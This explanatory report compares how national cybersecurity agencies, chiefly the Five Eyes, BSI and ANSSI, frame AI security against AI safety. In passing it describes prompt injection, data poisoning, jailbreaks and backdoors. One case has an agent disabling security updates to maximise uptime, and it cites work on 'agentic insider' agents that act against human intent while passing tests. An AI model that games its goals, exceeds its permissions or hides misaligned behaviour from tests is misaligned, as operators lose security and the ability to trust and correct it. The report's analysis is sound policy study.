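# How national cybersecurity agencies define AI risk: guidance from the Five Eyes, Germany and France

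## The agencies, their missions and what they have published

A national cybersecurity agency is the part of a government that defends the country's computer systems against attack. It warns of new threats, publishes advice, and helps when someone has broken into the systems of a hospital or a ministry. Some agencies also certify products and supervise the firms that must follow security rules. Most of this work has nothing to do with artificial intelligence, but since 2023 these agencies have issued more and more advice on AI. To write it, they have had to decide what they think can go wrong with an AI system.

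Many of the agencies that have published guidance are from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the French Cybersecurity Agency (ANSSI) have also published a good deal, sometimes together.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose daily work is fairly typical of these agencies, writes guidance for businesses, public bodies and individuals, and helps victims of attacks limit the harm and recover. It also has duties under the UK's rules on network and information systems, which cover operators of essential services. According to the ICO, the British data protection regulator, the NCSC monitors incidents under those rules, sends out early warnings and gives technical support to the "competent authorities", the regulators that enforce the rules.

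### Inside the intelligence services

In four of the Five Eyes countries, the national cybersecurity centre belongs to the signals intelligence agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Australia's history helps explain why. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) has been responsible for communications security since its founding in 1947 (ASD, 2022), a job that suited it because people who break codes know how codes fail. A royal commission of 1974–77 raised the new subject of "computer security" and recommended that the same agency take charge of it for the federal government. ASD's predecessor opened a Cyber Security Operations Centre in January 2010, which became the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) in November 2014.

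The ACSC is still part of ASD. ASD's *About* lists the whole agency's tasks as foreign signals intelligence, cyber security and offensive cyber operations. The Minister for Defence is responsible for ASD, according to the agency's *Who we are*.

The British NCSC calls itself "a part of GCHQ", the Government Communications Headquarters. The government formed it in 2016 from parts of GCHQ and MI5, the domestic security service. Its Canadian equivalent, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (Cyber Centre), opened in 2018 and is part of the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), according to *About the Cyber Centre*. CSE is Canada's foreign signals intelligence agency. Its legal mandate includes "active cyber operations" as well as cyber security, according to its *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2021-2022*.

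New Zealand also has a National Cyber Security Centre, called NCSC-NZ here to distinguish it from the British one. It is part of the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), according to GCSB's *National Cyber Security Centre*, and the bureau also leads on signals intelligence. The centre began in 2011 as a service for nationally significant organisations. NCSC-NZ's *Mō mātou Who we are* says that it took in the country's computer emergency response team, previously part of a business ministry, in July 2024.

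The United States splits the work between two agencies. One is the National Security Agency (NSA), its signals intelligence service. The NSA's director announced an AI Security Center on 28 September 2023, according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). The centre serves a narrower group than the NCSC or the Cyber Centre. U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* describes it as the focal point for best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks, intended to support the secure adoption of AI across the national security establishment and the defence industry.

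The NSA has renamed the centre, which is part of its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the Super Intelligence Security Center, and now writes "SI" instead of "AI" (NSA, *Super Intelligence Security Center*). The change follows an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order, published in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs federal agencies to use the new term in their communications but does not require them to alter historical documents, so readers will find both old and new names for the centre and the technology.

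### Outside the intelligence services

The other American agency is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It is the operational lead for securing the civilian side of the federal government and the national coordinator for critical infrastructure, such as power, water and telecommunications. CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, and ITPro's *What is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)* contrasts this with the NCSC's place in GCHQ.

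CISA's standing within the government is less secure than its publication record suggests. In November 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the White House had left the agency out of its new AI task force. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with the operators of critical infrastructure.

Germany's BSI started work on 1 January 1991 and is part of the Federal Ministry of the Interior. According to BSI, a 2009 change in the law allowed it to develop binding security standards for government agencies, so it can do more than advise. A 2015 law set minimum standards for critical infrastructure and required operators to report significant incidents to BSI. BSI later took on consumer protection and a security label for products.

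ANSSI reports to the General Secretary for Defence and National Security, whose office assists the Prime Minister (ANSSI, 2023). ANSSI's *What we do* lists regulation as one of the agency's five areas of work. The agency certifies products, helps design rules and monitors how organisations apply them. It has no offensive role, and its profile on the website of leHACK, a hacker conference, stresses that France keeps defensive and offensive missions strictly separate.

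Placing an agency inside a signals intelligence service affects what it knows. Such a service can watch foreign attackers at work, and the Cyber Centre credits its defences to the "unique advantage" of belonging to CSE. But outsiders often cannot check the evidence. ASD, for example, describes the details of its capabilities as "necessarily secret". The placement can also create a conflict of interest, because an agency that breaks into foreign networks may want to use the same flaws that it would advise a software maker to repair. France's separation of the two roles removes that conflict within ANSSI.

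I would not expect the split to explain everything, however, because agencies on both sides of it have signed the same documents on AI.

The agencies also share the mission of keeping systems secure, whichever ministry they report to, so they will approach an AI system by asking who might attack it and how.

### The vocabulary of security

Security specialists aim to protect three properties: confidentiality, which means that only authorized people can read something; integrity, which means that nobody has altered it without permission; and availability, which means that it works when someone needs it. The German BSI Act of 2009, for example, uses these properties in its legal definition of IT security (LawEuro's English version, *Act on the Federal Office for Information Security*).

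The agencies apply the same three goals, confidentiality, integrity and availability, to AI. The NSA names all three and describes the aim as protecting systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, the best-known of the joint documents, describes the goals in plainer words, as systems that work as intended, are available when needed and do not leak sensitive data.

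If a hospital uses an AI system to summarise patient records, confidentiality fails when an outsider can extract the records. Integrity fails when someone tampers with the summaries or the system's training data. Availability fails when the system is down and a doctor needs it. A power cut could cause such an outage by accident, but security work mostly starts by considering people who intend harm.

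That person or group is the adversary, such as a criminal gang, a foreign state or a resentful employee. A vulnerability is a weakness that the adversary can use. The attack surface is all the points where an adversary could try to get in, so it grows when the hospital connects its system to email or lets patients type questions into it. A threat model sets out who might attack, what they want and how they could get in. The hospital needs one before it can decide which defences are worth paying for.

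In their guidelines, NCSC and CISA use "AI" only for machine learning, that is, software that picks up patterns from data without a human programming the rules. This learning produces a model. A large language model has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. Its weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and they are stored in files, so anyone who copies the files has the model. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to interpret information, make decisions and act on its own, for instance by sending emails or running programs. "Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

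Machine learning also has weaknesses that ordinary software does not. Exploiting them, for example by corrupting the data a model learns from, is called adversarial machine learning. Defending against it is part of AI security, which means protecting an AI system from people who want to steal, corrupt or misuse it. The 2023 guidelines distinguish this from AI safety, which means preventing harm from the system's own errors, aims or capabilities, whether or not anyone attacks it.

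### Co-signing, and what a signature is worth

Agencies often publish together. Usually one or two of them draft a text and others add their names, which CISA calls "co-sealing". The NCSC and CISA led the 2023 guidelines, which have 23 signatories from 18 countries. Some signatories are not cybersecurity agencies, such as the FBI, South Korea's National Intelligence Service and Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs. The acknowledgements list another 17 organisations as contributors, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which are among the companies the advice concerns.

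An agency that signs the guidelines endorses their advice, but it did not necessarily write any of it and will not necessarily require anyone in its own country to follow it. The guidelines are public and voluntary. They are labelled TLP:CLEAR, which under the Traffic Light Protocol for sharing security information means that anyone may pass them on. The signatories offer the text "as is" and accept no liability for loss or damage from its use, except where the law requires it.

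The signatories change from one document to the next. CISA (2026) names six agencies behind the 1 May 2026 guidance on AI agents, all from the Five Eyes, so neither BSI nor ANSSI is included. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, this was the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance on agents. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) traces it to two joint documents from 2025, both in the NSA's list of releases.

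In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes agencies issued a statement in their own names, according to ExecutiveGov's *Five Eyes Agencies Urge Leaders to Strengthen Cyber Resilience in AI Era*. In October Canada led guidance on tokens, the fragments of text that providers count to measure the use of a language model. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* does not list the NSA among the co-authors. ANSSI's *Jointly led international publications* covers the French publications.

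American agencies also published three documents within seven weeks without foreign partners. Johnson (2026) covered the first in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, and Townsend (2026) covered the second in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*. In December, Eddy (2026) described the third in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*.

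### The main documents, 2023 to 2026

"Joint" means bodies from more than one country signed the document. A description without italics is used in place of a formal title, and a dash means the source doesn't name its intended readers.

| Date | Document | Lead author | Co-signers | Intended reader | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By Nov 2023 | *Principles for the security of machine learning* | NCSC | None (national) | Those who develop, deploy or operate machine learning | NCSC and CISA |
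| By Nov 2023 | *AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell* | BSI | None (national) | – | NCSC and CISA |
| By Nov 2023 | *Large Language Models: Opportunities and Risks for Industry and Authorities* | BSI | None (national) | Companies, authorities and developers | NCSC and CISA |
| Nov 2023 | *Guidelines for secure AI system development* | NCSC and CISA | Joint: 21 further bodies | Providers of AI systems | NCSC and CISA |
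| 22 May 2025 | Guidance on AI data security | NSA's AI Security Center | Joint: international partners | – | NSA; Edwards |
| 11 Aug 2025 | *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* | ANSSI and BSI | Joint | – | ANSSI |
| 3 Dec 2025 | *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (the computers that run physical plant) | CISA and ASD's ACSC | Joint: NSA and others | Operators of critical infrastructure | NSA; Edwards |
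| 1 May 2026 | *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | No single lead named | Joint: CISA, NSA, ASD's ACSC, Cyber Centre, NCSC-NZ, NCSC | Organisations that build or use AI agents, above all in critical infrastructure and defence | CISA; Mondaq |
| 13 May 2026 | *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* | ANSSI and partners | Joint | – | ANSSI |
| 22 June 2026 | Statement on AI and cyber resilience | Heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies | Joint | Business and government leaders | ExecutiveGov |
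| 16 Oct 2026 (reported) | Guidance on securing the environments in which developers test AI | CISA and NSA | Other US agencies (national) | Developers of frontier AI | Johnson |
| 20 Oct 2026 (reported) | Ten practices for incidents with rogue AI agents | NIST (the US standards institute), CISA and NSA | None (national) | – | Townsend |
| 22 Oct 2026 | *Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience* | Cyber Centre | Joint: CISA, ASD's ACSC, NCSC-NZ, NCSC | Organisations that use AI services | ExecutiveGov |
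| 3 Dec 2026 (reported) | Guidance on containing intrusions by AI agents | CISA | None (national) | Government agencies and critical infrastructure | Eddy |

The intended readers changed between 2023 and 2026. When CISA announced the 2023 guidelines, it stressed that they applied to all types of AI systems, not just frontier models. Much of the later advice is for organisations that use AI in their own operations. In October 2026, CISA and the NSA addressed the handful of companies that build the most capable models and discussed what those companies' own systems might do during a test.

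## AI security and AI safety: where the 2023 guidelines draw the line

The *Guidelines for secure AI system development* came out on 27 November 2023, less than four weeks after Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. NCSC's press release, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, presented them as the first of their kind to be agreed globally. *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, an NCSC blog post by Claire W from the same day, linked their key principle to the summit's emphasis on a "secure by design" approach. Secure by design means that a product's maker, rather than its customer, is mainly responsible for its security.

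The NCSC and CISA define neither "safety", the word in the summit's name, nor "security", the word in the guidelines' title, so readers have to infer the difference from what the agencies included and left out.

### Machine learning and its weaknesses

NCSC and CISA use "AI" to mean machine learning systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions by statistical reasoning. A note to the definition excludes systems that run on hand-written rules. A bank's fraud detector is therefore in scope if it learned from past transactions, but not if it follows an analyst's rule to block large transfers to new accounts.

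This definition covers systems from spam filters to chatbots, but not what a system does with its outputs. The guidelines give only one piece of advice on systems that act on their own outputs. If an AI component can change files or send data to other systems, the provider should restrict what it can do and add fail-safes if necessary.

The agencies single out machine learning because it creates new vulnerabilities. Adversarial machine learning, as they describe it, can target hardware, software, workflows and supply chains. An attacker can make a model worse at its task, let users do things they aren't permitted to do, or extract sensitive information about the model. Two examples in the guidelines are prompt injection, in which a language model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data or user feedback.

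All of this assumes that an attacker exploits a weakness. If a model classifies X-rays badly because its maker collected too few of them, the hospital sees the same symptom as it would after a poisoning attack, but the failure is not adversarial machine learning because nobody attacked the model.

### Who answers for whose security

Suppose a software firm sells a hospital a tool that summarises patient records using a language model the firm rents from another company. The hospital can't inspect the model, and the software firm can't see much of it either.

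NCSC and CISA respond to this by saying that providers should take responsibility for the security of users further down the chain, who often lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks. They define a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A provider that builds on someone else's component also counts as a user, so the software firm is a user of the rented model and a provider to the hospital. The model company should take responsibility for security outcomes at both the software firm and the hospital.

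Each provider should build in whatever protection it can and make the most secure setting the default. If it can't remove a risk, it should tell users further down the supply chain that they are accepting it and advise them on how to use the component securely. It should also supply good audit logs at no extra charge so customers can investigate incidents.

The agencies admit that building systems to be secure by design takes significant resources throughout a system's life, but argue that it prevents costly redesigns later. They ask companies to take responsibility for their customers' security, be radically transparent and accountable, and make security a priority for top management.

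"Responsibility" here doesn't mean legal liability. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* suggests that regulators might use the voluntary guidelines to define "reasonable" security under existing American laws. The rule also concerns only *security* outcomes. If the model reaches the hospital exactly as its maker built it and then gets a dose wrong, the rule doesn't assign responsibility for the error.

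### From design to operation

The advice is organized into four stages that follow the life of a software project. NCSC and CISA wrote it in the second person and present tense ("You release models..."), so it reads like a description of a team that already follows the advice.

During **secure design**, the team trains staff to recognise threats, draws up a threat model and checks that the task needs AI. It then compares possible models by their complexity, their training data and where their components come from. It treats any third-party model file it loads as untrusted code, scanning and isolating it, because opening such a file can run a hidden program.

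During **secure development**, the team checks its suppliers, records where its models, data and prompts are, and makes sure it can restore a good version after an attack. It documents the sources of its training data, the system's intended scope and its likely failures. It also tracks "technical debt", the problems that later result from shortcuts engineers take to get quick results. The agencies expect AI teams to accumulate a lot of it because they work fast and have few settled protocols.

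During **secure deployment**, the team protects the model from people who try to copy its weights or reconstruct it by asking it many questions. It publishes cryptographic hashes of the model files, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file, so customers can check that a model is the one its maker released. The team assumes incidents will happen and plans for them, and it releases nothing before a security evaluation.

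In the last stage, **secure operation and maintenance**, the team monitors the system's behaviour and inputs, provides automatic updates by default and shares what it learns. The team treats a major change to the data, model or prompts like a new version of the product, because such a change can affect how the system behaves.

Much of this advice would suit any software company. The agencies say they aligned the guidelines closely with existing practices for secure software, including NIST's.

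### The boundary in the text

The 2023 guidelines separate security from safety most clearly in their advice on releasing a model. NCSC and CISA call for security evaluation, such as red teaming, in which testers attack the system. In brackets, they also mention other tests "that are out of scope for these guidelines, such as safety or fairness".

The 2023 guidelines don't explain the brackets, which may simply reflect a division of labour. In Britain, at least, another body had just taken on safety testing. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), an article about translating "safety" and "security" into Chinese, dates the government's announcement of an AI Safety Institute to 2 November 2023. The institute's mission was to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

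The 2023 guidelines don't completely separate security from safety, because they also cover problems that can arise without an attacker. Under the guidelines, the threat model should consider what happens to users, organisations and wider society if someone compromises an AI component or if it "behaves unexpectedly". Once the system is running, the provider should watch for natural data drift as well as intrusions. Drift happens when real-world data comes to differ from the training data, as when a hospital starts to treat a different group of patients.

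The agencies also tell providers to consider whether they can "align, interpret and explain" a model's outputs. Alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what people intend, is a central topic of AI safety research. In the guidelines, it is one factor in choosing a model, useful for debugging, audit and regulatory compliance. The further reading includes *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 paper from the Center for AI Safety, alongside manuals on attack techniques, but the notes to the guidelines do not cite the paper.

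I read most of these passages as security advice that happens to touch on safety. The agencies ask providers to look for changes in behaviour "affecting security", because a sudden change may be a sign of a break-in. Looking for changes would not identify a model that has given bad answers since its first day.

### Is security a precondition of safety?

NCSC and CISA do make one direct claim about how the two are related. They call cyber security a "necessary precondition" for the safety of AI systems, as well as for their resilience, privacy, fairness, efficacy and reliability. They assert this in a single sentence and don't argue for it. For safety, the argument would need something like these premises:

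1. A system's safety depends on parts such as its weights, training data, instructions and filters.
2. An attacker who reaches those parts, or the system's inputs, can change how it behaves.
3. Somebody has the motive and the opportunity to do this.
4. Once an attacker has interfered, the system is no longer safe.

If all four are true, a system without cyber security is not safe.

Protection clearly depends on weights and filters when a chatbot refuses dangerous requests because its maker trained it to. The dependence is less clear when the protection comes from outside the AI system. For example, if a doctor checks every summary against the original record, that check remains in place even if an attacker corrupts the summariser.

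There is good evidence that attackers can change how AI systems behave. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reviews the methods companies used to stop language models from giving harmful answers. These methods reduced accidental harm, but attackers got around them easily. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) points out that even an emergency shutdown mechanism needs protection, since an attacker could disable it.

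The number of people who might want to attack a system depends on what it is. A hospital's internet-connected tool has many potential attackers, while a student's experiment on an offline laptop has few. An attacker can make a rare failure much more likely. Qi and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens by accident once in a million times, but that an attacker who controls the trigger can cause every time. On a service with a million requests a day, ordinary users would run into this failure about once a day. The provider could therefore measure a very low failure rate and still be unable to stop one person who knows how to trigger the failure.

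The weakest premise is that interference always makes a system unsafe. A thief who copies the training records violates the patients' privacy but doesn't change the model's answers. Qi and colleagues therefore say that security can "oftentimes" be a precondition for safety, which is more careful than the agencies' wording. They also cite Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), who found that a defence attackers had already beaten was still useful for safety because it made image recognition models more robust to common distortions.

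So the claim is too strong as a universal rule, but it holds up better as a claim about confidence. If attackers can reach a system whose safeguards are in its software, nobody can rely on those safeguards without securing them. Many of the systems the agencies worry about meet both conditions.

Cyber security is necessary for AI safety but not sufficient. It can ensure that nobody has tampered with the hospital's summariser, but the summariser may still list allergies that patients don't have.

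Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a self-driving car that is required to get into the right lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force anyone else travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. The car could meet the first requirement and still cause a crash, even if nobody had hacked it. Khlaaf criticises AI developers more broadly for confusing safety with a system doing what its makers intended, when the intention itself may be harmful.

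The mathematics shows the same gap. Qi and colleagues describe accident prevention as minimising a loss over the situations that a system normally meets, and security as minimising the worst loss that an adversary can cause. In symbols:

- Safety: choose θ to minimise E[L(θ, x)], with x drawn from ordinary use.
- Security: choose θ to minimise max L(θ, x), with x drawn from everything the attacker can try.

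Here θ stands for the model's settings, x for an input and L for the loss. An average cannot exceed the maximum. So if the attacker can choose any ordinary input, and both formulas use the same L, a system with a low worst-case loss also has a low average loss, and security *would* be sufficient for safety.

The two fields usually measure different losses. A security tester counts leaked records and failed filters, while a doctor counts patients given the wrong drug. Improving one score can worsen the other. For example, Lin and colleagues note that training a model to withstand attacks may reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

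The agencies still had good reason to insist on security, because people who work on safety do forget about it. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a framework for the risks of medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to get manufacturers to consider cybersecurity explicitly. Qi and colleagues found that a 2023 technical report on a language model, by Touvron and colleagues, used "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and that none of those five uses was in a discussion of AI security.

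### How researchers draw the line

Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by intention, the criterion that the guidelines imply. They define AI safety as avoiding *unintended* harm and AI security as withstanding *intentional* attacks. They illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, who send each other messages. If noise on the line might garble a message, Alice can add a checksum, a number that she calculates from the text, and Bob can repeat the calculation to check for errors. This doesn't work against an eavesdropper who changes the message and calculates a new checksum. To stop her, Alice and Bob need a code that depends on a secret key.

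Khlaaf instead distinguishes safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety prevents a system from harming its environment, and security prevents the environment from harming the system. This often gives the same answer as a test based on intention, but not always. A flood that destroys a data centre is a security matter for Khlaaf because the environment has harmed the system, even though nobody intended it. A criminal who uses a working chatbot to defraud a pensioner does intend harm, but this is a safety matter under Khlaaf's definition because the harm runs from the system to the outside world.

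Other definitions separate security and safety more sharply. Cisco (2025) bases security on confidentiality, integrity and availability, adds accountability, and describes safety as ethical, reliable and fair behaviour in line with human values. It treats the two as complementary parts of one risk framework. According to Lin and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report of 2025 counts malicious use as a safety problem.

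Researchers also disagree about whether AI security includes protection against the model itself. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defines security as protection against malicious actors "other than the model itself". Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, include the containment of "potentially malicious AI agents" in AI security. Some of these researchers have a financial interest in the field. Three work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI developers, and another co-founded a start-up that makes tools for monitoring agents. They disclose this, and RAND, a research organisation that employs several of their co-authors, had independent reviewers check the recommendations for bias.

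The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a standard vocabulary among the ten most cost-effective priorities for the field. Vocabulary also matters outside research. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and emphasised national security and criminal misuse. Chinese and Russian each have a single word that covers both safety and security. According to Qi and colleagues, the distinction was important in nuclear diplomacy because the United States could often share safety techniques with other countries more easily than security techniques, which might reveal its weaknesses.

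### Five cases

The table sorts five kinds of incident by the two main criteria.

| Case | Is there a hostile actor? | By intention | By direction of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a model's weights | Yes | Security | Security |
| Someone poisons a dataset | Yes | Security | Security, then safety if the model goes on to harm people |
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot | Usually | Security | Security for the chatbot's safeguards, safety for third parties |
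| A chatbot hallucinates an answer | No | Safety | Safety |
| An agent disables updates to maximise uptime | No human one | Safety | Safety, although the damage is to security |

Stolen weights are the easy case. There is a thief, and the thief takes something that belongs to the developer.

When a dataset is corrupted, the criterion can be applied only once someone knows how it happened. Mislabeled X-rays are a security problem if an intruder swapped the labels and a safety problem if an employee mixed them up. The resulting model may be the same in both cases, and the hospital has to stop using it, probably before anyone knows the cause.

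A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. The guidelines expect providers to protect users, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the potential victims are other people. NCSC and CISA address this briefly, by telling providers to prevent malicious uses of their systems.

Some people jailbreak models out of curiosity or for fun, so it isn't obvious that every jailbreak is hostile. Critics have argued that jailbreaks hardly matter, since the bomb-making instructions they produce are naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues reply that the safeguard is a critical property of the system, so breaking it is a security failure regardless of how useful the answer is. I find this a convincing reason to study jailbreaks, but a provider can't use it to estimate how much harm one will cause.

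A hallucination is a false answer that a model presents as fact. It counts as a safety problem because there is no attacker, and the guidelines recommend only that providers tell users about known limitations and possible failures. This is slightly inconsistent with the agencies' stated aim of helping to build systems that "function as intended", since a medical chatbot that makes up a treatment is not functioning as intended.

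The criterion of intention fails in the last case, which comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), the Five Eyes guidance on AI agents. An organisation tells an agent to maximise a system's uptime, and the agent turns off security updates because installing them would require a reboot. This is specification gaming, meeting the letter of a goal in a way that whoever set it did not intend. Nobody has attacked the system, so the criterion classes this as a safety problem, but the system is now missing security updates and the security team will have to fix it.

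Counting the agent as the hostile actor would solve this but create two other problems. It is hard to establish what an agent "intends", and if a badly chosen goal is enough to make an agent hostile, a large part of AI safety becomes AI security. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) takes roughly this approach. It uses the term "agentic insider threat" for an agent that acts against human intent because of a flaw in its training, and compares such an agent to an employee who has learned a subtly wrong version of the company's goals.

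The survey then claims that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. That is true only because the definition requires the agent to behave well in tests. The agent that turns off updates might do so in the first trial run.

### Do both fields need the same controls?

ASD's ACSC and its co-authors come close to saying that this sorting doesn't matter in practice, because the same controls help in every case. They call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks.

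This is a strong reply in the agent's case. Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access its task needs. If the agent has no permission to change the update settings, it can't turn updates off, whether it misread its goal or a hacker took it over, so the safeguard works without anyone having to determine intention.

Some practices from ordinary security can be adapted to jailbreaks, but progress has been slow. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute published a post, written with the NCSC, on adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a software flaw to its maker so that the maker can fix it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies thought that the new bug bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic, which reward people for such reports,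 could help. Eleven months later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks.

The reply fails for hallucinations. The hospital's summariser needs permission to read a record and write a summary, and with only those permissions it can still include an allergy that isn't in the record. Removing them would prevent the error, but the tool would no longer work.

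Security specialists may also discard measures that safety needs, because they tend to reject a defence once a single attack gets past it. Qi and colleagues warn that an organisation with this habit may neglect cheap measures that would not stop a determined attacker but would prevent many accidents.

Khlaaf objects to threat modelling itself, because it starts with a system that needs protection from the outside world and so is poorly suited to finding harm the system may do while working normally. She proposes borrowing the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, a description of the exact conditions in which a system should work properly. Even if no one ever tried to attack the summariser, the hospital and its supplier would have to write down which patients, kinds of record and medical decisions it is for, and then look for ways it could hurt someone when used inside or outside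 those limits.

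## Germany and France: a broad and a narrow reading of the mission

In April 2024 the German and French agencies, BSI and ANSSI, each published advice on generative AI, 25 days apart. BSI's list of risks starts with eleven that can arise when nobody attacks or misuses the model, such as a chatbot inventing a fact. ANSSI limited its advice to the architecture around the model and referred readers to other organisations for much of the rest. Differences in legal mandate explain less of this contrast than one might expect. Both agencies are outside the intelligence services, and both certify products.

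### ANSSI's recommendations of 2024

ANSSI's *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024) contains 35 recommendations for public bodies and companies that use language models to summarise documents, search them, answer questions or write code. ANSSI distinguishes the model from the AI system, which also includes the databases, filters, logs and user interface. The recommendations cover only how to secure the system's architecture.

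ANSSI leaves out data quality and model performance, which it describes as business criteria. How accurate or fast a model's answers must be, for example, depends on what an organisation built it to do. ANSSI also places ethics, privacy, intellectual property, business secrets and personal data outside its "area of expertise". For all of these subjects, it refers readers to NIST, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the French data protection authority CNIL, and BSI.

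The rest mostly concerns attacks, which ANSSI sorts into three kinds. Manipulation means sending malicious queries to a running system, infection means tampering with the training data or planting a backdoor, and exfiltration means stealing the training data, the users' data or the model's parameters. Besides the usual goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability, ANSSI includes traceability, which lets investigators reconstruct an incident afterward.

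Several of ANSSI's recommendations follow from the way neural networks store what they learn. A trained model can't check who is asking before it releases a patient's record, as a hospital's database can, because training blends all the records into the same set of weights. ANSSI therefore tells organisations to assume that anyone who can use a trained model may be able to recover its training data. The hospital should train the model only on data that all the model's users have a right to see. It can keep patient records in a separate database that checks each user's rights before passing any text to the model. If the hospital later retrains the model on users' questions, it has to reconsider access rights, since those questions may contain patient data.

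ANSSI applies the same reasoning to hosting, and considers a model as sensitive as the data used to train it. It also recommends separate technical environments for training, deployment and everyday use, and advises against retraining a model while people are using it. It tells organisations that rent a service such as ChatGPT or DeepL never to enter sensitive data into it.

ANSSI sometimes goes beyond the scope it set for itself. Because language models are unpredictable and sometimes hallucinate, it says that an AI system must not carry out critical actions without a human decision. Its examples include bank transactions, actions that physically affect people, and the creation of user accounts with special privileges. It also recommends having a way to work without the AI system if its answers become unreliable, and testing the quality of the answers before launch, although it had declared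 model performance out of scope. All of this advice applies even when there is no attacker. However, most of it aims to limit the damage from wrong answers, and ANSSI says little about how to make them rarer.

### The risk analysis for the Paris summit

ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025) is a joint risk analysis for the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Nineteen bodies from 18 countries co-signed it, including BSI, the British NCSC, Canada's Cyber Centre, and agencies from India, Singapore and South Korea. No American, Australian or New Zealand agency signed, although the analysis builds on the 2023 guidelines, which the NCSC published with CISA.

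ANSSI and its partners describe five main scenarios:

- An attacker breaks into the computers that host the AI system, using the same kinds of weakness as in any other break-in.
- An attacker compromises a supplier, such as the maker of a software library or a pre-trained model.
- An attacker uses the AI system's connections to get into other systems. The signatories worry most about connections to industrial machinery, which can act on the physical world.
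- Staff trust the system too much, fail to notice when it behaves oddly, or use chatbots that their IT department hasn't approved. Over time, the organisation may lose the ability to work without AI.
- An attacker corrupts a training database, and the system gives wrong answers.

Of the five scenarios, only the one about staff can happen without an attacker, and the failure in that one is mainly human. The signatories call the last scenario a "malfunction" but attribute it to sabotage. A diagnostic model that misreads scans because it had too little training data doesn't fit any of the five very well.

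The advice covers more than the scenarios. The signatories say organisations should decide how much autonomy to give a system according to the risk, and have a person approve its actions where necessary. They note that this helps against hallucinations as well as attacks. They recommend continuous monitoring for bias, but only for bias that could affect cybersecurity. Their checklist covers practical matters such as a supplier's financial health and whether a customer can get its data back from a provider. They also ask whether the developers collected their data "in a fair and ethical manner". Ten months earlier, ANSSI had declared ethics outside its expertise, but with so many signatories, it is hard to know which of them wanted the ethics question included.

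The signatories ask governments to support research and build the capacity to test and certify AI systems. They also want cybersecurity agencies to talk to AI safety institutes, with a clear division of responsibilities between them. This division assumes that a country has such an institute or an equivalent.

### BSI's wider programme

*Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch et al., 2024), a BSI report for companies and public authorities, describes 28 risks of large language models. Eleven arise in proper use, seven from misuse and ten from attacks. The first eleven exist largely because these models generate text by probability, their training data has flaws, and most users rent them from another company. A model may cite a scientific paper that doesn't exist, repeat a prejudice from its training data, or give two different answers to the same question. Since it writes fluently whether or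 not it is right, users may believe it too readily.

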